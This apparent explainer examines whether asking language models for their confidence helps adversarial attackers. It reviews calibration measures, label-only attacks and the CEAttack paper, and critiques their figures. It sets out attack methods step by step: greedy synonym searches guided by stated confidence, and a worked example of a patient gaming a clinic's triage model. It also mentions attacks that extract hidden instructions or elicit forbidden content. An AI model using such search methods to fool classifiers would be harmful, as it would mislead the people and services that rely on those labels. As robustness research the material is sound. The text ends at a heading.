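# Does asking language models how confident they are make them easier to attack?

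## What are confidence elicitation and adversarial robustness, and who said they conflict?

Confidence elicitation means prompting a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to report how likely its own answer is to be correct. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters the input to cause errors. Researchers mostly studied the two separately until Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) wrote in *Confidence Elicitation* that eliciting confidence "may be at odds with robustness". They worry that a confidence score meant for users also helps attackers.

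### Why developers ask a model how sure it is

A language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader cannot tell them apart by tone. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, argued that a reliable statement of confidence would tell users how much to trust each claim, including claims that nobody can check yet, such as economic forecasts. An automated system can also use the stated confidence to decide whether to pass a hard question to a stronger model, decline to answer, ask for human review, or use more computation (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *ConfidenceBench*). For example, a clinic might use a model to sort incoming messages into urgent and routine. Its software could file every message whose label comes with a confidence above 90% and send the rest to a nurse.

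One reason to ask a model for its confidence in words is that many companies do not release the probabilities their models compute for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Another is that these probabilities measure how likely the wording is rather than whether the claim is true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows." Each word follows naturally from the last, so the token probabilities are high, but the claim is false. Conversely, Lin and colleagues point out that a true claim with many possible phrasings may have a low probability in each of them.

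*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) also found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, the confidence that models stated in text usually matched their accuracy more closely than their own probabilities did, which the researchers had to estimate by repeated sampling. These models had all gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage that rewards answers people prefer. The result helped make simply asking a model for its confidence an accepted method. A year earlier, Lin and colleagues had needed to train GPT-3 specifically to do this.

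### How to get a confidence out of a model

The simplest way to elicit confidence is to ask the model for an answer and a confidence score in the same reply. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with four-option questions, asking for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 means a pure guess.

A model can also express its confidence in words instead of a number. Lin and colleagues used five words running from "lowest" to "highest", each covering a fifth of the probability range. Tian and colleagues offered phrases from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance" and converted them to probabilities in two ways. One used a survey in which 123 people said what such phrases meant to them. The other used how often the model was right on a set of practice questions when it chose each phrase.

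Tian and colleagues also had models give several guesses with a probability for each, and took the most probable guess as the answer. The idea comes from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before answering.

In another variant, the model answers first and a second prompt asks how likely that answer is to be correct. Tian and colleagues put the second prompt in the same conversation, while Xiong and colleagues put it in a new one, reasoning that people find errors in others' work more easily than in their own. Xiong's group also asked for a confidence at each step of a chain of reasoning and multiplied the results, which lowers the overall confidence quickly; five steps at 90% each give 59%.

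Self-consistency estimates confidence without asking the model to state it. The developer asks the same question several times, with the model's usual randomness switched on, and counts how often the answers agree. If 15 of 20 runs return "positive", the confidence in "positive" is 75%. This takes 20 calls to the model, while the other methods need one or two. Anyone who can call the model can use this method, including attackers.

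### Calibration, and what its usual measure misses

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Of all the answers it gives at 90%, nine in ten should be right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps with weights for group size:

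$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers and *n<sub>b</sub>* the number in group *b*. Take ten invented answers in two groups.

| Group | Answers | Stated confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 95% | 6 | 75% | 0.20 |
| Middling | 2 | 60% | 1 | 50% | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18. On average, this model's confidence is 18 percentage points away from its accuracy. Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.234 for the 2023 ChatGPT model on a set of science exam questions when it gave one guess, and 0.065 when it gave four. The ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the answers, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group can cancel out.

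A larger flaw in ECE is that a model can get a perfect score even when its confidence doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. If the model had given all ten answers 70% confidence, its ECE would be exactly zero because seven are correct, but the confidence would be useless for picking out the three mistakes. AUROC measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant 70% scores 0.5, which is chance. The confidences in the table score about 0.60, so they separate right from wrong a little, despite their worse ECE. Xiong and colleagues found that better prompts substantially reduced the ECE of the models they tested, but telling correct answers from incorrect ones stayed hard.

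ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 more recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished questions, asking each question three times. They scored the replies mainly with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) and doesn't require grouping the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest and therefore best scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of somebody who guesses at random and always says 25%. The quality of the confidence a developer gets in 2026 therefore depends heavily on the model. That finding is firmer than one the researchers stress, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, because the top two tie to three decimal places and a Brier score rewards more than calibration.

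### Adversarial examples, and what the attacker gets to see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model answer wrongly, while trying to keep its meaning the same. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a film review that complains of characters in "contrived situations" who are "totally" estranged from reality. When those words are replaced with "engineered circumstances" and "fully", the review is still negative, but a program that had classified it as negative now classifies it as positive.

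Their method, TextFooler, made such substitutions automatically. Against BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, it cut accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about a sixth of the words. Its attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that it turned into errors, was therefore about 87%. With this kind of attack, the altered text may not keep the original meaning. In a check on 100 reviews altered to fool a different, older model, human judges gave the altered text the same label as the original 92% of the time, so some of the "errors" were probably fair readings of a changed sentence. These attacks differ from jailbreaks, which are meant to make a chatbot produce something its developer has forbidden.

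An attacker's options depend heavily on their access to the model. With **white-box** access, the attacker has the model itself and can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output. With **soft-label** access, the attacker sees only the model's probabilities for each answer, say 83% negative and 17% positive. TextFooler, a soft-label attack, deletes one word at a time, measures how far the probability falls, and starts its substitutions with the words that mattered most. With **hard-label** access, the attacker sees only the answer, such as "negative". Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, call this the "most restrictive and realistic scenario". They also compared attacks under a query budget, which capped the attacker at 100 calls to the model. Budgets matter because companies charge for calls and limit their rate.

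The argument that hard-label access is realistic is based on how companies sell their models. A customer's software sends text to the company's API, the channel through which outside programs reach the model, and gets text back. Xiong and colleagues described GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way in 2023. Formento and colleagues report that researchers had come to regard soft-label attacks on large language models as unrealistic because an attacker must work from the final answer alone if the company doesn't release the probabilities.

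That was never true of every commercial model. OpenAI's developer guide *using logprobs* explains how to retrieve the logarithms of token probabilities ("logprobs"), and its code uses GPT-4 by default. OpenAI's later models seem to be more closed, if posts on its developer forum are a fair guide. One thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not support logprobs. In another, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted the probabilities as a cheap confidence signal for classification reports getting them after switching reasoning off. An attacker who can get such probabilities already has something close to soft-label access and probably gains little by asking the model how sure it is, so the dispute about elicitation is mainly about models that return only text.

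### The claim and its wording

Formento, Foo and Ng, of the National University of Singapore and the Singapore government research agency A\*STAR, presented their paper in April 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They reasoned that a model that returns only text can still write out how confident it is. If that confidence is even roughly calibrated, it gives an attacker an approximation of the probabilities the company held back. Their attack based on this idea succeeded more often than the hard-label attacks they compared it with.

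Formento and colleagues make the claim about robustness in their paper's conclusion, where they present themselves as the first to do so. The word "may" leaves open whether the conflict exists, and "at odds" specifies neither its size nor its mechanism. They did not use the claim to promote the work. It is not in the abstract, and their conference slides, *Confidence Elicitation Attacks* (2025), end with three conclusions about the attack and none about a conflict. They repeat the claim in an appendix on defences, but they do not recommend that developers stop asking models for their confidence. They write that the research community should not stop working on elicitation, and they doubt that blocking it or adding noise to the numbers would be a workable defence.

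Their main experiments compared one attack with others on the same unchanged models. They did not compare a model that can state its confidence with an otherwise identical one that cannot. "Robustness" in their sentence therefore means robustness against an attacker who can read the confidence, though the sentence is easy to misread as a claim about the models themselves.

At least three claims can shelter under "at odds", and they need different evidence.

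The narrowest claim is that **elicitation helps an attacker search**, meaning that an attacker who sees the model's stated confidence finds a working adversarial example more often or with fewer calls. Formento and colleagues tested this. Chen, Tang and Chen (2025) took up the idea within the year in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs*, using as their signal how a model's stated confidence shifts between differently phrased prompts. A clean test keeps the model fixed and varies only whether the attacker sees the confidence.

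A different worry is that **attackers could target the stated confidence itself**. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower the stated confidence and counted any resulting changes in the answer. Such an attack can do harm without causing any wrong answers. In the clinic described earlier, an attacker who could keep every confidence below 90% would send all the messages to the nurse, even though every label was still correct. This risk exists because somebody acts on the stated confidence, and it would remain even if that confidence didn't help attackers find adversarial examples.

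The broadest claim is that **better calibration itself weakens robustness**, so a model that states its confidence more accurately would be easier to fool, even for an attacker who never sees that confidence. Formento and colleagues do not claim this. They expect attacks like theirs to grow stronger as calibration improves because the attacker will get a clearer signal. Testing the broader claim would require attacking models that differ in calibration, with the same access to each. The closest evidence in their paper suggests the opposite, if anything. They describe GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, as both better at stating its confidence and harder to fool, but the models differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence about calibration.

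## Why would a stated confidence help an attacker?

A stated confidence is a graded signal, meaning an output that shows an attacker how close an input is to changing the model's answer, and not only whether it has changed. An attacker who can read such a signal can improve an input step by step. The argument that this makes a model easier to attack has four premises:

1. The attacker can send the system many variants of an input.
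2. The system reports its confidence, or does so when asked.
3. The reported confidence tends to fall as an input gets closer to a change of answer.
4. The attacker has no equally cheap signal from another source.

If all four hold, an attacker with a fixed query budget should succeed more often with the confidence than without it.

### Where the argument can fail

The system's operator may be able to stop an attacker from sending many variants. *You Only Query Once* (2021), a study of image classifiers, notes that a defender could lock out users who send too many slight variations of one image. Formento and colleagues suggest a similar check for text, and would also look for users who ask for a confidence or who keep getting lower confidences back. Such checks can miss some attacks, and the image study describes ones that look for a single alteration that works on most images, spreading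 their queries over many images so that each appears only a few times. Some attackers get only one try even without these checks. A job applicant whose CV is screened by a model only once cannot test 50 versions of it, unless the applicant can practise on the same model elsewhere.

The attacker may also be unable to see the model's confidence. In the clinic described earlier, the software reads it but the patient doesn't. A patient who can tell whether a nurse or a machine handled the message still learns whether the confidence was above 90%, which is a crude graded signal.

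A model doesn't need to be well calibrated for its confidence to fall as the input nears a change of answer, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that it will. A model that overstates every confidence by ten points is badly calibrated, but an attacker can still use its numbers because they fall when they should. The model in the earlier example that said 70% every time had a perfect ECE, but its confidence would not help an attacker. The attacker needs the number to move in the right direction when one word changes in one text, whereas ECE and AUROC compare answers to different questions. Confidence would not fall in this way for a model that rounds nearly everything to 90% or 95%, or one that stays highly confident right up to the point where its answer changes.

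Finally, the attacker may have another signal that costs just as little, such as token probabilities, where the company provides them. Self-consistency, which is measured by running the model repeatedly and counting how often its answers agree, is another option but is much less precise for the same money. To tell a true 80% from a true 75% with reasonable certainty this way, an attacker would need roughly 560 runs of each version of the text, instead of one or two calls. If the model runs with its randomness switched off, the repeated runs all agree and the attacker learns nothing from counting them.

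An attacker can also get a graded estimate from labels without relying on the model's randomness. Liang and colleagues' PivotAttack holds a few words of a text fixed, changes the others at random, and counts how often the answer stays the same. If it nearly always does, the fixed words are probably what keeps the answer the same, so the attack replaces them. In a film review that mentioned "one great character interaction", fixing "great" alone was not enough to keep the answer the same, but fixing both "great" and "character" was. Each estimate takes several calls, and much of the method's design goes into deciding where to use them.

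### A search with and without the confidence

Suppose a patient wants to jump the queue at the clinic by getting a message that the model labels "routine" relabelled as "urgent". The message has five words that the patient could replace, with ten synonyms for each. Counting the original word, there are eleven options in each position, so the number of altered messages is

$$11^5 - 1 = 161{,}050.$$

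A patient who can read the confidence doesn't need to try them all. In a greedy search, the attacker takes one word at a time, tests its ten synonyms, and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most. If none lowers it, the original word stays. This search tests at most 5 × 10 = 50 altered messages. Formento and colleagues' attack works in roughly this way and also changes at most five words. An invented run might go like this:

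| Word | Messages tested so far | Lowest confidence in "routine" for this word | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 92% | Starts the search |
| First | 10 | 84% | Keeps the synonym |
| Second | 20 | 86% | Restores the original word |
| Third | 30 | 71% | Keeps the synonym |
| Fourth | 40 | 58% | Keeps the synonym |
| Fifth | 44 | Answer changes to "urgent" | Stops |

If the patient had seen only the labels, the first 43 replies would all have been "routine", and the patient would have had no reason to prefer one synonym to another. With the confidence, the patient can tell after ten tests that one version of the message is closer to the goal than the original.

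The confidence is less useful than the comparison of 50 with 161,050 makes it look. If changing a single word is enough, a patient with only the labels can find the change by testing the 50 messages that differ in one word. The confidence starts to matter when at least two words have to change, since there are 1,000 messages with two changes and 10,000 with three. How much it helps also depends on how many of the altered messages work. Random guessing takes about 100 tries on average to find one that works if 1% of them do, and about 9,500 if only one in 10,000 does.

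The greedy search can also fail where an exhaustive one would succeed. Two changes may work together even though neither lowers the confidence alone, in which case the attacker discards the first and never tests the pair. An attacker who can make enough calls to try every combination would therefore do better to ignore the confidence. It is useful to an attacker who can make dozens or hundreds of calls but not 161,050. The search can also take more calls than tests. If the attacker has to request the confidence in a second prompt, 50 tests take 100 calls.

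### What attackers do with labels alone

Real hard-label attacks don't search exhaustively. Many first change a lot of words at once, until the answer is wrong, and then undo as many changes as they can while keeping the answer wrong.

*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the model makes a mistake. It then restores the original words one at a time, each time choosing the word that brings the text closest to its original meaning while keeping the answer wrong. It stops when restoring any other word would correct the answer. Finally, it looks for closer synonyms for the words that are still changed. The attacker measures closeness of meaning with separate software, without querying the target model. These attackers therefore have a graded signal, but it measures how much the text has changed rather than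 how close the model is to a different answer.

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also starts by changing many words. It then estimates each word's importance from whether further substitutions change the label, and uses these estimates to reduce the number of changes.

It makes sense for an attacker who sees only labels to start from a wrong answer, because a label is most informative when both outcomes are equally likely. Suppose that 2% of small changes to the original text would change the answer. A label then carries only about 0.14 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. For a text right at the edge, where half of all small changes would switch the answer, a label carries a full bit. The attacker therefore has good reason to reach the edge quickly, even if that means badly mangling the text. An attacker who also sees a confidence can get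 useful feedback from the first small change.

In the clinic example, restoring words in this way takes at most 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 checks once the patient has a message that works. That is fewer than the 50 tests of the greedy search, so the confidence may not reduce the number of tests for a short text. It helps more with longer texts. With 100 replaceable words, restoring them could take up to 5,050 checks, whereas a greedy search through all of them would test at most 1,000 altered texts. These are worst cases, and real attacks take shortcuts, but the difference explains why Formento and colleagues expect rate limits to hurt hard-label attacks in particular.

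How much a stated confidence helps also depends on how well the attack works without it. Using only labels and 100 calls per text, Liang and colleagues turned 93.5% of a small Qwen2.5 model's correct answers into errors on one dataset, Yahoo. A stated confidence could hardly have improved on that. After the same model had extra training for the task, the figure was 46.2%, which leaves much more room for a stated confidence to help.

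### Easier to find, but no more numerous

Asking for a confidence in a separate prompt, after the model has answered, changes how hard it is to find an adversarial example but not whether one exists. If 30 of the 161,050 altered messages fool the clinic's model, the same 30 fool it whether or not the patient can read a confidence. Asking for the answer and the confidence in one reply changes the model's instructions, so the model might answer some messages differently.

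"Robustness" can therefore mean two things. Robustness as a property of the model is the share of inputs for which no permitted change causes an error. Robustness against a particular attacker is the share of inputs for which that attacker, with a given kind of access and query budget, fails to find such a change. Asking the model for its confidence can reduce its robustness against a particular attacker without affecting its robustness as a property of the model.

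*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) notes that theoretical work had concentrated on whether adversarial examples exist. It suggests that a learning method could also count as successful if its model's adversarial examples are hard to find. One of the paper's geometric cases shows how much that difficulty can vary. A classifier divides a flat map with a straight line and gives each side a different label. An attacker may move a point anywhere within a small region around it and wants to know whether any such move changes the label. If the region is a diamond, the attacker can find out by checking the labels at its four corners. If it is a circle, no fixed number of label checks is always enough, because the line may cut off a sliver too thin for those checks to detect.

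Now suppose the classifier also reports an exact score that rises in proportion to the distance from the line. Readings at any three points that aren't in a row are enough to locate the line, and so to answer the question for the circle too. The score doesn't move the line, so the same points are vulnerable as before. A language model's stated confidence is far less exact than this score, so it would save an attacker much less work.

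Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask how many queries an attacker needs to cause at least half the errors that someone with complete knowledge of the model could cause. They prove that on one artificial task, for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, this number grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. They argue that a model may be defensible against an attacker with few queries even when no model for the task could withstand one with unlimited queries. Their attackers see only labels. Adding an informative confidence to each reply would weaken this kind of protection because the attacker would learn more from each query.

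Nearly all published robustness figures for language models measure protection against particular attacks, since nobody can test every altered text. A new attack that uses the model's stated confidence can therefore lower the figure for an unchanged model by finding weaknesses that earlier attacks missed. Developers could also use the confidence to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

Which meaning matters depends on the threat. Where calls are expensive or limited, the number of calls an attack needs may determine whether anyone attempts it. That number matters less when one successful example is enough and can be reused indefinitely, because the attacker has to search only once.

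### How much does each extra bit save?

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to put a number on the relation between what a model reveals and what an attack costs. They treat an attacker as somebody trying to learn a hidden fact, such as the text of a developer's secret instructions to the model. Their measure of leakage is the mutual information *I*, the number of bits by which one reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about that fact on average. According to their formula, an attacker who accepts a probability of failure ε needs at least this many queries:

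$$N_{\min}(\varepsilon) \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

For a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is 6.64 bits. An attacker would then need at least 664 queries against a model that leaks 0.01 bits per query, and at least 67 against one that leaks 0.1 bits. Doubling the leak halves the minimum number of queries. Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% raises that minimum by only 50%.

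The two researchers tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks aimed to extract hidden instructions, get the model to produce forbidden content, or recover text that researchers had tried to make the model forget. The attacker saw either the answer alone, the answer with the model's visible reasoning, the answer with its logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities), or all three. With answers alone, attacks needed about a thousand queries. Adding logits reduced this to about a hundred, and visible reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. These are round figures, and elsewhere in the paper the reduction from revealing both logits and reasoning is given as roughly a factor of ten, so its exact size is uncertain.

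They also estimated the leakage in each case with a separate neural network and plotted it against the number of queries on logarithmic scales. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leakage, the points should follow a line with a slope of −1. For attacks that chose each query based on earlier replies, the fitted slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. Kaneko and Baldwin write that none differed significantly from −1, but they report p = 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Its slope of −1.03 is still very close to −1.

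For attacks that just tried one paraphrase after another, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. These attackers didn't use the extra information, so it didn't help them. The argument that stated confidence helps an attacker likewise depends on the attacker being able to send variants one at a time and choose each based on the last reply. An attacker who has to submit them all at once would gain much less.

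The formula itself is wrong as a general lower bound. Take a hidden fact that is either yes or no, with even odds, and suppose that each reply reveals it without error. The leak is one bit per query, and a single query settles the matter. For a failure probability of one in a thousand, however, the formula demands log₂(1000) ≈ 10 queries. An attacker who starts with one bit of uncertainty never has to gather more than one bit, however much certainty is required. The printed proof goes wrong by treating an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains as a lower limit on the information the attacker must collect. Fano's inequality, the standard result on which the proof draws, gives a weaker bound for a yes-or-no fact:

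$$N_{\min}(\varepsilon) \ge \frac{1 - h(\varepsilon)}{I}$$

Here *h*(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability ε. At a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is 0.92 instead of 6.64.

The original formula is more accurate in other cases. When the hidden fact has a huge number of possible values, as a secret text does, a separate derivation in the paper yields the formula, provided that the replies are independent of one another once the fact is fixed. When each reply is only a weak and noisy hint about a yes-or-no fact, the number of queries grows with log(1/ε), though not with the exact constant in the formula. The measured slopes don't depend on the proof, so they are better evidence than the theorem for the claim that attacks need fewer queries roughly in proportion to what a model reveals.

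Kaneko and Baldwin did not measure verbal confidence, so applying their result to it is an inference. Their attacks also had different aims from an attack that swaps synonyms to change a label. Logits are precise numbers for every token, while a stated confidence is usually one rounded number or one word. A word from a five-step scale can add at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits to a reply, and it adds almost nothing if the model nearly always picks the same word. Even a stated confidence that varies helps an attacker only to the extent that it reflects how close the answer is to changing.

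When one of their attacks had no logits, it estimated the likelihood of particular replies by sampling the model's output. The gap between a thousand queries and a hundred therefore partly reflects the difference between a graded signal that takes many queries to obtain and one that takes few. An attacker faces much the same difference between a text-only model that declines to state its confidence and one that states it.

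## What did the first experiment do and find?

Formento and colleagues tested whether the confidence a model states in words could be used to guide an attack on it. They used two small models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each model, they tried to alter 500 texts from each of three public datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, which the model must label positive or negative. AG-News contains short news items about world affairs, sport, business or technology. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether the human race would go extinct without chlorophyll. The attacker could rewrite the text but not the model's instructions, which the researchers assumed already asked for a confidence.

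### From twenty guesses to one score

Formento and colleagues' attack, CEAttack, first prompts the model for up to 20 guesses at the label (six for StrategyQA). It then prompts the model to rate its confidence in each guess on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". Many guesses give a finer signal than a single rating, which would often stay the same when the input changes slightly.

CEAttack combines the guesses and confidences using a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities. For a film review, it gives the plausibility of each possible split between "positive" and "negative", such as 80/20 or 50/50. It has one parameter α for each label, which works like a tally of points. A guess with "Lowest" confidence adds one point to its label's tally, and a guess with "Highest" confidence adds five. The score for a label *c* is the mean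 of the distribution:

$$\mu_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

Each label's score is its share of all the points, and the label with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The following invented example has four guesses and uses the simplest reading of the method, in which each label starts with one point.

| Text | Guesses and confidences | Points for positive | Points for negative | Score for positive |
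|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Positive (High, Medium, Low), negative (Medium) | 1 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.71 |
| One word replaced | Positive (Medium, Low, Lowest), negative (Medium) | 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.64 |
| Two words replaced | Positive (Medium, Low), negative (High, Medium) | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 | 0.43 |

The guesses affect this score more than the confidence words do, because even a guess with "Lowest" confidence counts in favour of its label. If all 20 guesses are "positive", the score for "positive" is 0.99 when every confidence is "Highest" and 0.95 when every confidence is "Lowest". If only 12 of the 20 are "positive" and every confidence is "Medium", the score drops to 0.60. The attacker is therefore mostly measuring how far the guesses in a single reply agree, which is closer to self-consistency than to the single confidence score a user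 would normally see.

CEAttack then picks up to five words at random and looks up synonyms for each, apparently ten in the main runs. It uses the greedy search described earlier to try to lower the score of the current label. To keep the meaning the same, it rejects any altered text whose similarity to the original is below 0.84, where 1 means identical. A separate program, the Universal Sentence Encoder, measures similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.

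### The film review

Formento and colleagues show how the attack changed one review. The reviewer concedes that a film has "a few fanciful touches" but calls it "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Llama labelled the original review positive, with a score of 0.13 for "negative". Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised that score to 0.33. Replacing "look" with "heed" then raised it to 0.78 and changed the label to negative. An attacker who could see only the labels would have seen no change after the first replacement.

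Formento and colleagues treat the altered review as still positive, which is doubtful. "Refreshingly" was the clearest praise in the sentence, and its replacement, "blithely", suggests carelessness. "A blithely serious heed at young women" is not English, and a person who had to label the review might well choose "negative". The search continued after the label changed, replacing "fanciful" with "awesome" and "humor" with "fun". The new words are, if anything, more positive, but the score for "negative" rose to 0.94 and then 0.97. This may be because the sentence begins with "although", so stronger praise in the first half makes the second half read more like a complaint.

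Formento and colleagues say their synonym list allows only vetted replacements, but their own examples suggest that the vetting ignored context. In a news item about a footballer who was going to miss a match, "miss" became "senorita". In another, the operating system Unix System V became "Unix System volts". In a StrategyQA question, "the War to End All Wars", meaning the First World War, became "the War to Conclude All Wars", which obscures the clue a reader needs to answer.

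Other researchers have found the same problem in similar attacks. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four widely used replacement methods often produced words that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers generally disagreed that the new words preserved the meaning. But a text can keep its correct label even if a new word differs in meaning from the one it replaced, so judgements of whole texts are more relevant here.

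Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, asked ten volunteers to label short film reviews that five label-only attacks had altered to fool BERT. Depending on the attack, the volunteers chose the original label 63% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People would probably do better on CEAttack's texts, which had to stay closer to the originals. CEAttack required a similarity of at least 0.84 on an angular scale, which is about 0.88 on the cosine scale that Guo and colleagues used. Their altered reviews averaged between 0.75 and 0.87 on the cosine scale.

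Even so, 0.84 may be too low. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used surveys to find similarity limits that match human judgement, and concluded that attacks needed much stricter limits. When they tightened the limits on meaning and grammar, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. A similar drop would leave CEAttack with few successes, although its rivals would lose many of theirs too.

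### Success rates

Formento and colleagues compared CEAttack with three attacks that don't use the model's confidence. Self-Fool asks the model itself to rewrite the text with synonyms and tries up to 20 times. Like the label-only attacks described earlier, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack start by changing many words and then work back towards the original. The table gives each attack's success rate.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before attack | Self-Fool | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | CEAttack |
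|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SST-2 | 90.6% | 2.2% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama, AG-News | 61.6% | 0.3% | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 60.2% | 1.7% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 87.9% | 3.6% | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral, AG-News | 66.0% | not reported | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Mistral, StrategyQA | 59.9% | 1.2% | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

CEAttack has the highest rate in every row, but two of its leads are small enough to be due to chance. On SST-2 with Mistral, it changed about eight more answers than TextHoaxer out of roughly 440. On AG-News with Llama, it changed about 12 more than SSPAttack out of roughly 310. The lead on StrategyQA with Mistral is borderline, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the other three. The attack is also fairly weak in absolute terms. On SST-2, four in five of Llama's correct answers stayed correct under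 attack, and the model still classified 72.7% of all the reviews correctly.

A simple explanation for the high success rate on StrategyQA is that Llama was close to guessing. It answered about 60% of these yes-or-no questions correctly, and many of its correct answers were probably fragile. In the four StrategyQA examples that Formento and colleagues print, the wrong answer had a score of 0.49, 0.43, 0.34 or 0.13 before the attacker changed anything. TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, which don't use confidence, also did much better on StrategyQA than on SST-2. The quality of the confidence scores is a less likely explanation. Llama's AUROC was only 0.66 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.97 on SST-2, so a confidence-guided attack might be expected to do worse on StrategyQA.

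Formento and colleagues describe Llama as well calibrated on StrategyQA because its ECE was only 0.049, but a low ECE does not show that a model's confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

The AUROC figures seem to measure how well the score separates positive reviews from negative ones, rather than correct answers from wrong ones. This would explain why the paper reports a related measure separately for "positive" and "negative" on the two datasets with two possible answers, but not on AG-News, which has four. An accurate classifier gets a high AUROC of this kind almost automatically, so the 0.97 on SST-2 is weaker evidence than it looks that the score identifies the model's errors.

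### What a success costs

Formento and colleagues present CEAttack as more efficient than its rivals. Its successful attacks on Llama with SST-2 took 25.6 queries on average, compared with 83.0 for SSPAttack and 171.3 for TextHoaxer. These averages leave out the failures, which an attacker also has to pay for. Over all attempts, CEAttack used more queries than SSPAttack, 21.8 against 11.1. Dividing the average over all attempts by the success rate gives the number of queries an attacker spends for each success:

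| Model and dataset | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | CEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SST-2 | 296 | 114 | 111 |
| Llama, AG-News | 125 | 163 | 139 |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 78 | 27 | 19 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 242 | 94 | 130 |
| Mistral, AG-News | 91 | 174 | 112 |
| Mistral, StrategyQA | 64 | 28 | 22 |

By this measure, CEAttack is the most efficient in three of the six cases, and its threefold advantage over SSPAttack on SST-2 with Llama almost disappears.

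A "query" also seems to mean one version of the text, not one call to the model. In a test with only one synonym for each of five words, CEAttack averaged 5.7 queries on AG-News. The original and five altered texts make six versions, which is close to that average, while counting both prompts would give about twelve calls. CEAttack therefore makes about twice as many calls as it reports queries. The rival attacks may also have made two calls per version in the experiment, if they got their labels through the same two prompts, but a real attacker who wants only a label needs one. If CEAttack's figures in the table are doubled and the others are left as they are, it no longer has the lowest figure in any of the six cases.

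The calls are also long, because each reply lists up to 20 guesses or confidences. On the SST-2 texts with Llama, a simpler version that asked for one guess and one number took about five hours, while CEAttack took 17.5. TextHoaxer took 6.5 hours and SSPAttack 23. TextHoaxer was faster than CEAttack and SSPAttack on every dataset with both models.

### How much of the gain comes from the confidence?

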